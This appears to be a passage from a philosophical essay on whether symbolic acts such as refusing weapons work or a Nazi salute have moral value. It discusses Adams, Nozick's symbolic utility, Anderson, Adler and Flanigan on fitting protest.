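The puzzle also arises without religion. On 17 June 1940 the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a leader of Protestant resistance to Hitler, was sitting outside a seaside café with his friend Eberhard Bethge when the loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. People jumped up, some onto chairs, and sang the national anthem and the Nazi party's song with their arms outstretched. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute too. "Raise your arm! Are you crazy?" he whispered to Bethge, who stood dazed. He explained later that they would now have to take risks for very different things, and that the salute was not worth the risk.

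Bethge took this as a change of strategy. Bonhoeffer had opposed the Nazis publicly in the 1930s and was moving toward the conspiracy against Hitler, which he served from a post in German military intelligence. The Nazis executed him for it. Adams considers his role in the conspiracy heroic but not martyrdom, because a conspirator keeps his opposition secret and so isn't testifying.

Adams would like the story of Bonhoeffer's life better without the salute, and he expects that most people, religious or not, would have admired a refusal, though he does not claim that Bonhoeffer ought to have refused. Since he doubts that refusing would have done any good, he has to find something else to admire in it. Bonhoeffer's case suits this purpose better than George's because George would help to make weapons if he joined the laboratory, whereas raising an arm in a café hurts nobody. If there is something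 wrong with the salute, it probably lies in what the gesture means.

### Taking sides

Adams agrees that saluting would damage Bonhoeffer's character if Bonhoeffer saw it as abandoning his ideals. But giving this as the reason he should have refused assumes that an empty salute amounts to abandoning them, which is what needs explaining.

Truthfulness is a more promising explanation. Martyrs testify, people expect testimony to be true, and the salute was a kind of lie. Adams tests this explanation by comparing the salute with other lies. As a conspirator, Bonhoeffer had to deceive people constantly, yet most of those deceptions are much easier to accept than the salute. Someone else might refuse to escape from the Nazis with forged identity papers because he would have to lie about his name. People would admire him far less than someone who refused to salute, if they admired him at all.

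Adams concludes that it matters what the testimony is about. Testifying on a great moral or religious question means taking a side for or against something, unlike stating one's name and address. Refusing to make a gesture of loyalty to Nazism is an important way of being against Nazism. He holds that being for the good and against the bad is a major part of virtue and the main source of martyrdom's value.

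He later built a general account of character on the same idea. In *A theory of virtue* (2010), a summary of his book, Adams describes moral virtue as "persisting excellence in being for the good", in attitude as well as act. Bradley explains in a review of the book, also titled *A Theory of Virtue*, that to be for something is to be disposed to favor it in what one does, wants or feels. A nurse who works hard for her patients and is glad when they recover is for their health in this sense. She can be for it without ever making a speech or carrying a banner about it, so Adams still has to show why anyone needs symbols.

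### Why it takes a convention

Adams starts by distinguishing natural signs from conventional ones. A natural sign is connected with what it signifies by cause and effect. Diligent students used to burn their lamps late, so "the midnight oil" came to stand for diligence. A conventional sign, such as a word or a salute, has its meaning because people agree on it. Both kinds of sign can mislead. A student can leave her desk lamp on and go to the movies, and a family can leave the lights on to make burglars think that somebody is home. Even people who would feel uneasy about lying to a burglar don't mind leaving the lights on. Adams argues that this is because the lights aren't testimony, and so can't be false testimony. To testify or to lie, a person has to commit herself to something, and she can do this only within a system of mutually understood intentions, such as a language.

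Adams holds that a martyr who dies rather than give the Hitler salute objects to expressing loyalty to something evil, not to the position of his arm. The martyr might seem to have died for an arbitrary rule, since an outstretched arm means loyalty to Hitler only because Germans treat it that way. Adams replies that convention settles how people in a given place express loyalty, but expressing love of the good is good in itself, whatever form it takes.

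He also argues that without conventions people could hardly be for or against anything general. A dog can love its mistress, like gentle treatment and dislike harsh treatment, but it can't be in favor of gentleness or opposed to meanness as such. Adams thinks people can because they can use symbols to declare where they stand, "to others or to ourselves". If he is right, George needs words of some kind to oppose chemical warfare rather than merely recoil from a photograph of its victims.

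Adams allows that a person can be against something without openly expressing it, but he thinks this is difficult. Someone living under persecution may have good reason to hide her hatred of the regime, but after a while she may wonder whether she really opposes it or only wishes she did.

She might be as opposed as ever and have lost only her own evidence of it. Adams seems to mean more than this, since he holds that expressing a loyalty gives it more reality. But Bonhoeffer is a difficulty for this stronger claim. He hid his opposition for years, yet it was clearly more than a wish, because he was risking his life for it. The worry applies to people who neither speak up for what they claim to believe nor act on it.

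Accepting a job also differs from saluting in that it has no agreed symbolic meaning. Adams concedes that keeping one's hands clean is hardly a matter of conventional symbolism, but says that it still expresses one's loyalties in one's life. George can also give his refusal a conventional meaning by stating his reason. If his letter says that he will not help to make nerve gas, it declares his opposition even if it is thrown away, because he wrote it in a language that other people understand. A letter that merely thanks the laboratory for its offer does not declare this opposition, even if he has told himself why he is writing it.

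### People who can change very little

Adams doubts that Bonhoeffer had a significant chance of improving matters in 1940, or that he could estimate his chances. He complains that most modern moral philosophers have nothing to offer a person in this position, because they treat ethics as guidance for action. He thinks ethics is also about how to live well, and that helplessness is a large part of life. People are helpless as infants and again when they are dying. In between, they may have to live with a disease or a dictatorship they can't defeat, and even lucky people can only watch most of the events they ought to care about.

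People in such situations can still be for some things and against others, and one obvious way to do this is to express it. Adams thinks this is why acts of martyrdom matter so much for persecuted minorities and prisoners in concentration camps. His more everyday example is sending cards and flowers to a sick friend whose illness one can't treat. If the flowers cheer the friend up, that is because he is glad that his friends are for him. A consequentialist could agree and value only the cheering up, but she would have more trouble explaining why people sit beside a friend who is unconscious and won't wake, unless they do it to comfort themselves.

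Adams returned to the subject in *Monotheism, Worship, and the Good* (2025). Part of the book comes from a sermon he preached in Los Angeles a few weeks after two colleagues, friends of nearly twenty years, died. He asked the congregation what a person does when she can't change what she really wants to change, a question he suspected was somewhat un-American.

The philosopher Richard Boyd thought that Adams made too much of helplessness. Boyd is an indirect consequentialist, who judges acts by the practices they belong to and practices by their results. He believes that people have difficulty caring for one another largely because of bad social, economic and political structures, and he regards moral theory as mostly a branch of political economy. Someone with these views will want to reduce helplessness by changing those structures.

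In *Anti-Consequentialism and the Transcendence of the Good* (2003), Adams replies that this would leave plenty of helplessness. Even in the best society anyone can hope for, people will still die, take chances and fail, and end up on the losing side of disputes. Adams suspects that Boyd most hopes to remove political helplessness. But Adams notes that his own influence seems puny to him, although he has more than a fair share of it through his vote, good education, and enough money to make political contributions. In a fairer world his influence would probably be smaller, because he would be one of some six billion people with conflicting views about how things should go. Making power more equal would help those who have the least, but nobody would have much.

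Boyd's kind of consequentialist can tell the helpless refuser that refusing to take part in evil is a practice that does good on the whole, even if his own refusal won't. Adams does not find this inspiring, unless the refuser is really thinking that by following the practice he is at least standing for the good.

That is probably true of many refusers, but an inspiring thought can be mistaken. A sceptic could say that Adams has described a consolation for people who can't do anything useful, not a reason to act. But Adams also argues that part of loving something is wanting to find significant ways of being for it, so a person who loves the good and hates evils has reason to express this in symbols. This makes the symbolic act intelligible for someone who has these loves, but it doesn't establish how much he should give up for it.

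Moreover, George can do nothing about the weapons, but if there is no paint factory, he can still support his family by taking the laboratory job.

### When a symbol should give way

Adams thinks that a realistic chance of achieving a significant good or preventing a significant harm will usually matter more to a person who loves the good than a purely symbolic act. If Bonhoeffer had a unique opportunity to make a plot against Hitler succeed by passing for a Nazi, it would have been irresponsible of him not to salute. If no resistance inside Germany had any hope, refusing to salute might have been the best way available to him of being against Nazism. Adams guesses that Bonhoeffer's actual situation lay between these two, and was closer to hopeless than Bonhoeffer could believe.

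Even so, Adams won't conclude that Bonhoeffer should have refused. A man who conspires against an evil regime is also against it, even if he knows the conspiracy is hopeless. Adams distrusts any general rule about how to be for the good in such a situation, and calls the choice a matter of vocation.

Adams adds that a symbolic act can lose its expressive value if it is likely to do too much harm to the concerns it expresses. Williams's original story seems to be such a case, because George's replacement would be more zealous, and the people who may suffer as a result are the ones for whose sake he refuses. In the altered story his refusal does them no harm, so this limit doesn't apply.

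His refusal does leave his children worse off when there is no other job. George doesn't refuse in order to express concern for them, but if he refuses because he cares about innocent people, his concern should include them. A salary would also be a significant good for a family in need, and he could easily get it. Adams's own limits therefore give George's wife a strong case that he should take the job. George could answer that refusing isn't purely symbolic, because it also keeps him from doing the experiments. But he would then be relying on something like Kutz's view of complicity, which Adams's theory of symbols doesn't establish.

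The choice is simpler if the paint factory is hiring at the same pay. George loses nothing by working there, so even a slight expressive value is enough to favor it. Adams therefore gives George a reason to choose the paint factory, whereas Smart's consequentialist sees no reason to prefer either job.

Bradley complains that Adams has no principle for deciding when one way of being for the good is more excellent than another. He contrasts Adams with the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that a virtuous person loves each good in proportion to its value. Adams objects that people are right to care far more about a few others than about everyone else, though the few are no more valuable. Bradley thinks a version of Hurka's principle can survive this objection, since human beings may be unable to care enough about everyone. He regards Adams's view as a list of excellences to fall back on only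 when theorizing has failed. Adams doesn't accept that lacking a single principle means giving up on explanation. But without one, George has no way to measure his opposition to the weapons against his devotion to his family, and if anything Adams's point about caring most for a few people favors his wife.

Adams also holds that symbols may not replace ordinary goodness. He approves of the biblical prophets who denied that worship had any value in lives without justice. In the 2025 essay, he adds that St Paul rebuked prosperous Christians in Corinth for eating their own lavish food at the Lord's Supper while poorer members went hungry. The same complaint would apply to someone who refused weapons work but cheated his tenants.

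Boyd read Adams as criticizing people who don't protest when they are sure it will do no good. Adams denied this. He wanted only to explain why it makes sense to admire those who do protest, despite the obvious consequentialist reasons not to. Adams's theory can answer the charge that George's refusal is pointless, but it can't show that George would be wrong to take the job.

### Whose ally one is

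Adams considers the objection that symbolic reasons are self-regarding. Morality is supposed to concern how people's lives affect others, and what an act expresses about the person who does it affects others much less than what the act causes. People therefore often consider it selfish to refuse to use evil means for a good end in order to keep one's hands clean. Adams partly agrees, saying that it would be selfish to always put the expressive value of one's own life ahead of results.

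Adams replies that the objection is mistaken about what other people want. If people saw one another only as instruments and obstacles, they would care only about the effects of each other's conduct. But they also want partners and friends, so they care what others are for and against, because this affects whom they can ally themselves with. A good person, he writes, is not only useful but also "an ally of the Good and of those who love the Good".

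Adams's later work on virtue fits this reply. He argues that virtues can concern oneself as well as others, and that one form of self-love is both virtuous and unselfish. But on Bradley's account of the theory, someone who pursues the good for selfish reasons is not being for it in an excellent way, even if the results are good. So Adams would give little credit to a chemist who refused mainly in order to admire himself.

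The reply is harder to apply when nobody learns of the refusal. Suppose George chooses the paint factory, never mentions the laboratory, and outlives the older chemist who made the offer. The people the weapons threaten can't join forces with him or take comfort in his support, because they have never heard of him.

The potential victims might still have an interest in what George is for, since people can have a stake in facts they never discover. A woman whose husband mocks her to his friends has a complaint even if she never finds out. A villager in the path of the gas might similarly prefer a world with one fewer chemist willing to make it for a salary. But George would have been just as unwilling if the laboratory had never approached him. The villager's preference is about the sort of man he is, so his refusal adds something only if acting on an allegiance makes it more of an allegiance.

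Adams thinks it does, and because he counts expression to oneself, a secret refusal can qualify. Davis (2019), in *Symbolic Values*, similarly argues that people need symbols to represent facts about their identity to themselves as well as to others, and that doing so helps them control how they act. George might remember turning the laboratory down and find it easier to think of himself as someone who opposes such work. But if this makes him more willing to oppose it later, that is only another of Williams's remoter effects.

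The reply works better as a reason not to accept the job. Suppose George takes the post and works on nerve gas for twenty years, privately disapproving throughout. It would be strange to call him an ally of the people the gas threatens. By accepting he would have changed sides, or at least stopped being on theirs, whether or not they knew his name, whereas refusing would have left his allegiance as it was.

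How much the villager would want George to sacrifice for this is a separate question. If his replacement would make the same gas, she might well tell him to take the money and feed his children. Adams appeals to what people want from their partners and friends, so George's wife also has an interest in whose ally he is, as do his children. She might agree that he shouldn't be on the side of the weapons and still think he is not much of an ally to his family if he lets them go short for a refusal nobody will ever hear of. Adams has shown that other people can have a stake in George's refusal, but some of those with the largest stake may want him to take the job.

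### What depends on God

When Adams presented the essay, some listeners asked whether the argument works only if there is a God, or at least a transcendent good, to affirm. He thought not. The argument requires that being for the good is morally good, whether or not it has any effect, and probably that moral goodness is worth more than the results it produces. An atheist can accept both claims. A strict consequentialist will reject the second, and Adams says he isn't trying to refute her.

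His belief in God does bear on the reply about allies. Adams argues that an omnipotent God could bring about any result without human help, but that even God can't have people's free allegiance unless they give it. So God has reason to care more about what people's actions express than about what they cause. On this view, God has a stake in whose ally George is, even if no human being does.

Theism also allows a larger kind of symbolic act. Most of what people do for the good is piecemeal, because they know only a little of it and can affect even less. Adams says that he has an inkling of a goodness beyond anyone's understanding, but that in practice he must work on making his essay a little clearer than the last draft. In worship, he thinks, a person can be for the good as a whole by naming and praising it. He points out that the Kaddish, the Jewish prayer most closely associated with mourning,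 hardly mentions death and consists mainly of praise. The *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture, advises people to give up acting for the sake of results and to offer what they do to God as a sacrifice. An atheist could admire these practices but would have nothing to make such an offering to.

God matters again if someone claims that George has a duty to refuse. In *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods* (2002), Adams takes moral obligations to be the commands of a supremely good and loving God. In *Responses* (2002), he allows that unbelievers may reasonably base obligations on whether a society's requirements are good or reasonable, though he thinks this leaves people's obligations less definite. He also thinks that people of all faiths and none first learn to recognize what is good through shared practices. A believer and an unbeliever could therefore both admire George's refusal but disagree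 about what would make it a duty.

Vocation depends on God too. Adams says there are far more goods worth loving than anyone can love, and that God invites or commands each person to love particular ones. A believer in George's position could pray about whether God was calling him to care for the strangers or the salary. An unbeliever might agree with Adams that he would be standing for something good either way, but he could not expect anyone to tell him which good to choose.

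## Whether expression gives a reason to act: Nozick, Anderson and fittingness

Adams's theory gives George no way to weigh his opposition to the weapons against the salary. The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a formula that allows for such weighing. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he argued that people can rationally choose an act partly for what it stands for, and he tried to fit this idea into decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose among options given one's beliefs and preferences.

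### Three kinds of utility

Nozick came to the formula through a puzzle that he published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A very reliable predictor shows you two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed, and the predictor has put a million dollars in it if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both. Since the closed box's contents are already fixed, you will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the closed one. But nearly everyone who takes both finds the closed box empty, and nearly everyone who takes only the closed box gets a million.

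People who take both boxes go by *causal expected utility*. They multiply the value to them of each possible result by the probability that it would come about if they did the act, counting only what the act can influence, and add up the products. People who take one box go by *evidential expected utility*, which instead uses the probability of each result given that they do the act, whether or not the act influences it. Leaving the $1,000 is excellent evidence that the other box contains a million dollars, even though it doesn't put the million there.

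Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, reviewed Nozick's book in the London Review of Books in 1994. He reported that some of Nozick's students had asked why everybody was so sure that one way of reasoning must be right and the other wrong. People's intuitions also change with the stakes. Someone who would leave $1,000 behind might not leave $900,000. Nozick's solution was to count both kinds of reasoning, each with its own weight.

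He then added a third kind. An act has *symbolic utility* for a person when it stands for something that matters to her, so that some of the worth of that thing passes to the act. The "decision value" of an act A is the weighted sum of all three:

DV(A) = Wc·CEU(A) + We·EEU(A) + Ws·SU(A)

CEU, EEU and SU are the act's causal expected utility, evidential expected utility and symbolic utility, and Wc, We and Ws are the weights the person gives them. She should choose the act with the highest decision value.

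The following numbers for George are invented. He has no other job to go to, so his salary gives accepting a causal utility of 5, compared with 0 for refusing. Accepting stands for siding with the weapons and has a symbolic utility of −20, while refusing has +20. The evidential terms are equal. (They might not be. If chemists with George's upbringing tend to decide alike, his refusal is evidence that others are refusing, though it doesn't cause them to.) Equal terms cancel out, and Wc is 1. The decision values, leaving out the evidential terms, are then:

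| Weight on symbols (Ws) | Take the job: 5 − 20·Ws | Refuse: 0 + 20·Ws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.125 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 |

George should refuse if he gives symbolic utility a weight above 0.125, which is the gap in causal utility (5) divided by the gap in symbolic utility (40). If his family were desperate and the salary were worth 30, the weight would have to exceed 0.75.

If the paint factory is hiring at the same pay, the causal gap is zero and any positive weight on symbolic utility decides the matter. William Barron says in *Rationality, Evolution, and Symbolic Utility* (2001) that he and Wesley Cooper applied symbolic utility in this way to the problem of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good meals because it has no reason to prefer either. But any slight preference, such as a liking for bright colors, would also settle the matter for George. Symbolic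 utility has to do more than break ties if it is to answer George's wife.

It is also unclear how much of a thing's worth passes to an act that stands for it. A lapel badge against chemical warfare stands for the same cause as George's refusal. If the cause's full worth passed to both, wearing the badge would be as valuable a gesture as giving up the salary. His wife might suggest that he take the job and wear the badge at the laboratory. On the simple arithmetic above, this leaves the threshold at 0.125, because he could also wear the badge if he refused, so it adds the same amount to each option. To help her case, the badge would have to cancel some of what taking the job stands for. Nozick's formula can allow for that by changing the −20, but it doesn't determine how large the change should be.

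### Where the weight comes from

George might put the weight at 0.2 and his wife at 0.05, so they could agree about every utility in the example and still disagree about what he should do. Hacking notes that Nozick's proposal allows a continuum of decision rules and leaves each person to choose a point on it. He compares it with a booklet that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap published in 1952, which set out infinitely many methods of predicting the future, from jumping to conclusions to ignoring all evidence. A rational person was supposed to choose a method they were comfortable with. Hacking thinks Carnap's project was a dead end, though he grants that the resemblance proves nothing against Nozick.

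Cynics may object that if people put a figure on what their acts mean, they will think about morality as merchants do. Hacking thinks this complaint misunderstands what rational choice theory is good for. A company or a town council uses it to combine its members' competing opinions and reach a decision without falling out, which it can do even if nobody can show that the decision was right. George and his wife might therefore agree on a weight as couples agree on a budget. That would end the quarrel, but she could fairly say that she had compromised without being convinced.

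Another of Nozick's ideas might explain why George should give the symbolic term a large weight. In his 1991 Tanner Lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, he considers what people gain by having principles. Others can rely on a person of principle, and she can rely on herself, because holding something as a principle makes breaking it later worse for her. She may also define herself partly by her principles, and they can give her life more unity. Barron reports that on Nozick's view a symbolic act can help someone resist temptation by letting one choice stand for many others. George might feel that if he takes this job, he will take whatever the next employer asks of him.

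If he is right about that, he is appealing to one of Williams's remoter effects. If he is thinking of who he is, his wife can point out that he is also a man who looks after his children. Nozick also notes that people can trade some of one goal for more of another, but that principles don't work like that. This is a problem for his own formula, in which George trades what his refusal stands for against money at a fixed rate. With a weight of 0.2, he should accept any salary worth more than 8. The formula can't represent a chemist who would not make nerve gas for any salary unless that chemist gives symbolic utility an infinite weight or value.

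Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility*, defends Nozick by drawing on a 1926 essay in which Frank Ramsey showed how to measure a person's beliefs and preferences from her choices among bets. Ramsey's method required propositions that the person doesn't care about for their own sake, which he called *ethically neutral*. A proposition is ethically neutral for her if she never prefers one of two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true. For most people, whether a tossed coin lands heads is neutral when nothing depends on it. Cooper argues that since Ramsey had to recognize that some propositions are not neutral, something like symbolic utility belongs in the framework from which theorists construct expected utility. He concludes that decision value should replace expected utility as the central idea in the theory of how people ought to choose, and that expected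 utility is a good enough approximation when nothing symbolic is at stake.

The altered version of George's case resembles Ramsey's test, because the laboratory makes the same gas whether George or the other man works there. If George still prefers that the other man make it, "George works on nerve gas" is not ethically neutral for him. Cooper's argument suggests that such a preference need not be confused. But Ramsey's method measures how much George cares, which doesn't answer his wife's question about how much he should care.

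Pincione and Tesón, in *Simbolismo político contraproducente*, the Spanish version of a 2001 article, argue that ordinary decision theory can handle symbolic acts without a symbolic term. Many people value playing tennis whether or not it makes them fitter, so playing is itself the result they want. The only difference between someone who dances for money and someone who dances just to dance is that the second has a shorter causal chain between what he does and what he wants. Similarly, a person who wants to express support for a principle brings about the result he wants by expressing it. George could then include the worth of having refused in the causal utility of refusing, and Ws would be unnecessary.

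Pincione and Tesón see that this could become empty, since one could call any act rational by saying that the person must have wanted to do it. They therefore ask for independent evidence of what the person wants. A man who has paid for dancing lessons and told his friends that he loves dancing probably does value dancing for its own sake. George might similarly point to other offers he has turned down to show that his opposition to the weapons is long-standing. This would be evidence of how much refusing matters to him but, like Ramsey's bets, it would not show that he is right to care so much.

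### Anderson on expressing what one has reason to value

To say whether George is right to care, we need a way to judge his attitudes as well as measure them. Elizabeth Anderson tries to provide one in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She holds that an act is rational when it adequately expresses rational attitudes towards people and things. On her account, valuing something means responding to it in a certain way in feeling, deliberation and conduct, and different things merit different responses. People love their children, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools. A father who treated his children only as useful would be valuing them in the wrong way, however much he gained from them.

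On this view, results matter because people matter. George cares whether his children eat because he loves them, not because he is supposed to increase the amount of good in the world. A person who loves her friend will normally try to help him, so a theory that judges acts by the attitudes they express still gives her plenty of reason to consider the consequences. She also has reason to do things that won't help, such as keeping a promise to a friend who has died.

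In a 2000 article, Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes distinguished expressing an attitude from communicating it. A person expresses an attitude by manifesting it in what she says or does, but to communicate it she must also intend an audience to recognize it, as in Grice's account of meaning. A widower who tends his wife's grave in a deserted churchyard expresses his love for her without communicating it. Barron describes a character in the film *Quest for Fire* (1981) who looks back at a valley where his band has had bad luck and kicks turf towards it. His enemies don't see it, and his companions, who feel much as he does, learn nothing from it. Barron thinks the value of the gesture lies in what it evokes in the man himself.

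Anderson would locate the value elsewhere, because she thinks an act can express someone's attitude inadequately even if the person feels that she has expressed it perfectly. Shared norms help to determine what counts as adequate. A man who forgets his friend's wedding has failed to show her the regard he feels, and he can't make up for this by feeling it more strongly. Similarly, George can't make working on nerve gas compatible with respect for its victims by telling himself that he respects them, even though the victims won't know.

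This gives George a better answer to his wife than the formula does. He can say that the people the gas threatens merit his respect, and that nobody who respected them would take a salary for making it. But she can reply in the same terms that their children merit his love, and that a father who loved them would not let them go short. So Anderson's test doesn't favor the refusal over the salary unless George can show that one of these attitudes should prevail. Anderson denies that all goods can be measured on a single scale, so she would not accept the 5 and the 20 in the worked example, or a formula that adds them together. But she describes the conflict better than the formula does, because on her account George and his wife are both asking how he can do right by people he ought to care about, rather than comparing a gesture with a salary.

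George can sometimes do right by both the victims and his family. If he can get other paid work that is only slightly worse, he shows proper respect for the victims by refusing and shows his family adequate love by taking the other job. If refusing would leave his children hungry, he will probably fail someone whatever he does.

### Adler's doubts about what laws say

The legal scholar Matthew Adler criticized theories of this general kind in *Expressive Theories of Law: A Skeptical Overview* (2000). He was writing about lawyers and philosophers who hold that what a law expresses bears directly on whether it is morally acceptable. Some say, for instance, that a government wrongs members of a religious minority when it puts up a display whose message is that they are outsiders. Adler takes such theories to be about linguistic meaning, the kind a sentence has, and argues that this meaning has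 no moral importance in itself. When what a law expresses seems to matter, he thinks that something else matters instead, such as the harm the message does to people who receive it.

Anderson and Pildes replied in the same journal that Adler had misunderstood what they meant by expression. They meant the attitudes that laws and policies show, not statements that legislators make to the public. A city that leaves one neighborhood's sewers broken for decades may show contempt for the people who live there without saying anything to them.

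Their reply deals with the part of Adler's case that depends on treating a law as a kind of sentence, but his challenge can also be put to Anderson's theory of individual action. Suppose two towns each have a weapons laboratory, and both laboratories make the same gas. People in the first town regard working at the laboratory as a declaration of support for the weapons, while people in the second think of it as a job like any other. George feels the same way about the weapons in either town. If he has a stronger reason to refuse in the first town, a follower of Adler will ask why a difference in local opinion should matter morally, apart from its effects on those who hold it.

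A defender of Anderson could say that someone who cares about the victims will care about appearing to dismiss them, as a mourner cares about wearing the wrong clothes to a funeral. But appearing to dismiss them seems to matter mainly because the victims or their friends might find out. A stronger reply is that George's reason is much the same in both towns, because making gas to kill people is incompatible with respect for them under any convention. On this reply, the expressive theory depends less on symbols than Adams's does. It is also less able to explain why someone should refuse to do something that is wrong only because of what it stands for, such as giving a salute.

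### Flanigan on resistance that is bound to fail

Edmund Tweedy Flanigan (2023) offers a different reason to refuse, which doesn't depend on adding up utilities. *Futile Resistance as Protest* begins with a puzzle about self-defense. According to the usual principles, a person may harm an attacker only if doing so will help to avert the attack and nothing less harmful would work. A victim who has no hope of stopping a much stronger attacker therefore seems to have no right even to scratch his face. But most people feel sure that a rape victim may scratch her attacker's face, and that slaves may rise against their masters, whether or not it does any good.

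Daniel Statman and Helen Frowe suggest that the victim does successfully defend something, either her honor or her moral standing. Flanigan doubts that the rules of self-defense apply to such things. Someone who had already lost her honor would have nothing left to defend, and since nobody can lose their moral standing, it is unclear what a victim who defends it is preventing. Frowe's version also has an odd consequence, because she adds the threat to the victim's standing to the physical threat. A beating and the insult that comes with it might together be serious enough to justify killing the attacker, even if neither is on its own. A victim whose only options were to kill or do nothing would then be entitled to kill in response to a beating.

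Flanigan thinks the victim is protesting, that is, expressing her rejection of what her attacker is doing. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist, described how he fought the "slave breaker" Edward Covey. He told Covey that he meant to resist "come what might", since Covey had treated him like a brute for six months. Covey never beat him again, but Douglass had decided to resist whether or not he would win. Flanigan holds that he was justified because fighting back was the *fitting* response to how Covey had treated him, as gratitude is to a kindness. She regards fittingness, the relation between a response and what merits it, as a basic idea that one can illustrate but not reduce to any other.

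A fitting protest must be proportionate to the wrong, directed by the protester at those responsible, and adequate. Flanigan explains adequacy with a rule borrowed from Anderson, to "act so as to adequately express attitude B toward Z". A mumbled "thanks" is not an adequate response to someone who has saved your life, and saying "no" may not be an adequate response to an attempted murder. Adequacy sets a minimum for protest, whereas defensive force should be no greater than the defender needs.

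In *Radical Protest and Moral Justification*, a 2025 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Flanigan applies the same idea to politics. The members of the White Rose, who distributed anti-Nazi pamphlets in Munich, lost their lives without bringing down the regime. Bobby Sands died on hunger strike in a British prison, and Flanigan says his death did little to hasten the end of the conflict in Northern Ireland. Flanigan asks readers to judge such people both by what they achieved and by whether they spoke well. The essay also counts an official who resigns over an unjust policy as a protester on a smaller scale, which brings the view close to George and his colleagues.

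How well George does under the three conditions depends on what he writes to the laboratory. If he takes the paint job and never mentions the other offer, he hasn't directed a protest at anyone, and Flanigan says that shouting into the void isn't fitting protest. He can meet this condition by telling the older chemist that the research is wrong, since the older man is partly responsible for it. Even a letter the chemist never reads might meet it. Flanigan argues in a footnote that a person can say something to someone who refuses to listen, and suggests that what matters is whether the other person could have listened. The two-line letter that gives no reasons is weaker on adequacy, because a polite note seems a feeble response to a plan to gas people. This account may therefore require George to do more than turn the job down.

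Flanigan is mainly concerned with people who resist wrongs done to themselves, but the laboratory doesn't wrong George. Drawing on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, Flanigan argues that a person who ignores his victim's urgent claims treats her as if she had no standing to make them, and that it is fitting for her to insist that she does. This can't explain why George's protest would be fitting, because nobody has denied his standing. But Strawson also discussed people who feel indignant on behalf of others, and it makes sense for a chemist to feel indignant about what the gas will do to strangers.

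Even if indignation is the fitting response, perhaps it is enough for him to feel it without acting on it. Flanigan replies that in many cases the feeling is incomplete without an outward act. Somebody who feels grateful but never says so, for example, has failed to give thanks. Christopher Bennett, whose view of dissociation also relied on a comparison with thanks, takes up this question in *The Problem of Expressive Action*. People do many things that express an emotion and seem to serve no further purpose, and it is not obvious what reason they have for doing them. Rosalind Hursthouse described a woman who, in a wave of hatred, gouges out the eyes in a photograph of her enemy. Hursthouse thought that people do such things intentionally but for no reason. Pincione and Tesón would presumably say that the woman's reason is that she wants to gouge out the eyes. Bennett thinks an expressive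 act can have a better justification than that, because it can symbolically acknowledge the importance of the situation that prompted the emotion. A funeral does this for a death, and can do it well or badly.

George's refusal is more like the funeral than the photograph. He needn't be in a rage when he writes his letter, and he can explain what his refusal responds to and why he thinks that merits refusing. He can also be wrong, because if he had misunderstood and the laboratory were making vaccines, his refusal wouldn't fit anything, however strongly he felt.

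### Called for, but not required

The argument so far shows that a refusal can be fitting, but not that anyone has a duty to refuse. Flanigan places fitting responses between those that are permitted and those that are required. Gratitude for a kindness is more than permitted, since it would be odd to call it one of several acceptable reactions. But nobody has a duty to blame everyone who deserves it. If a response is fitting, that is a reason in its favor, which other considerations can outweigh.

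Flanigan says in *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest* that a fitting response is permitted, "all else equal", and that if it is permitted it is justified. This permission is valuable to the victim of an attack because it shows that she may do something that would otherwise be wrong. George hardly needs it, since nobody thinks that declining a job offer wrongs the laboratory. His wife's complaint is that he would be wronging his children, which amounts to denying that all else is equal.

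Flanigan thinks victims may do less than would be adequate, because usually only they would have grounds to complain and because resisting may bring more harm on them. The article on violent protest describes "The Talk", in which Black parents in the United States teach their children to be polite to police officers, whatever the officers do. The parents do this to keep their children from getting hurt, not because they deny their children's right to object to mistreatment.

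George has less of this latitude. Flanigan writes that people who protest on behalf of others can fail to do enough, because they owe the duty to someone else. George can't waive the complaints of people who will be gassed, as a victim can waive her own. If this is right, fittingness puts more pressure on a bystander than on a victim, which is surprising if refusing is thought of as optional. But Flanigan also says that if there is a duty to resist at all, other moral considerations and the person's own interests can override it. George's children are such a consideration. Fittingness therefore doesn't prove that George must refuse, but his wife can't conclude that refusing would be pointless just because he has no duty to do it.

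They also can't settle the matter by putting a number on how fitting the refusal is. A funeral is the fitting response to a death, but a mourner whose child falls ill during the service should leave, and she doesn't work this out by subtracting one amount of fittingness from another. Flanigan remarks that protest and defense can't straightforwardly be added together, because different principles govern them. George might accept that refusing would be fitting but that he shouldn't do it. He could then look for another way to protest, such as telling the older chemist what he thinks of the research.

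### When the symbol defeats the value

All three accounts face a difficulty when an expressive act harms the people it is meant to honor. Pincione and Tesón take their main example from Nozick. Someone supports minimum-wage laws to show concern for the poor, though he believes these laws make the poor worse off. The argument doesn't depend on whether he is right about the laws. Nozick thought this person could be rational because of the symbolic utility of his support, but he conceded that a rational person might do better to find another way of showing concern without these bad effects.

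Pincione and Tesón think that Nozick fails to distinguish several kinds of supporter. One expects the law to do harm but thinks that his public support for it will do good, perhaps by encouraging others to give to charity. He is consistent. Another cares more about being seen on the right side, or feeling that he is on it, than about the poor. He is also consistent, but he isn't what he claims to be. A third sincerely cares most about helping the poor and supports the law knowing that his support will not help them. Pincione and Tesón consider him irrational and suspect that very few people are like him. They argue that most people who seem to be like him have misunderstood the economics. A single vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little incentive to study the effects of a policy, and they tend to accept theories with short and vivid chains of cause and effect.

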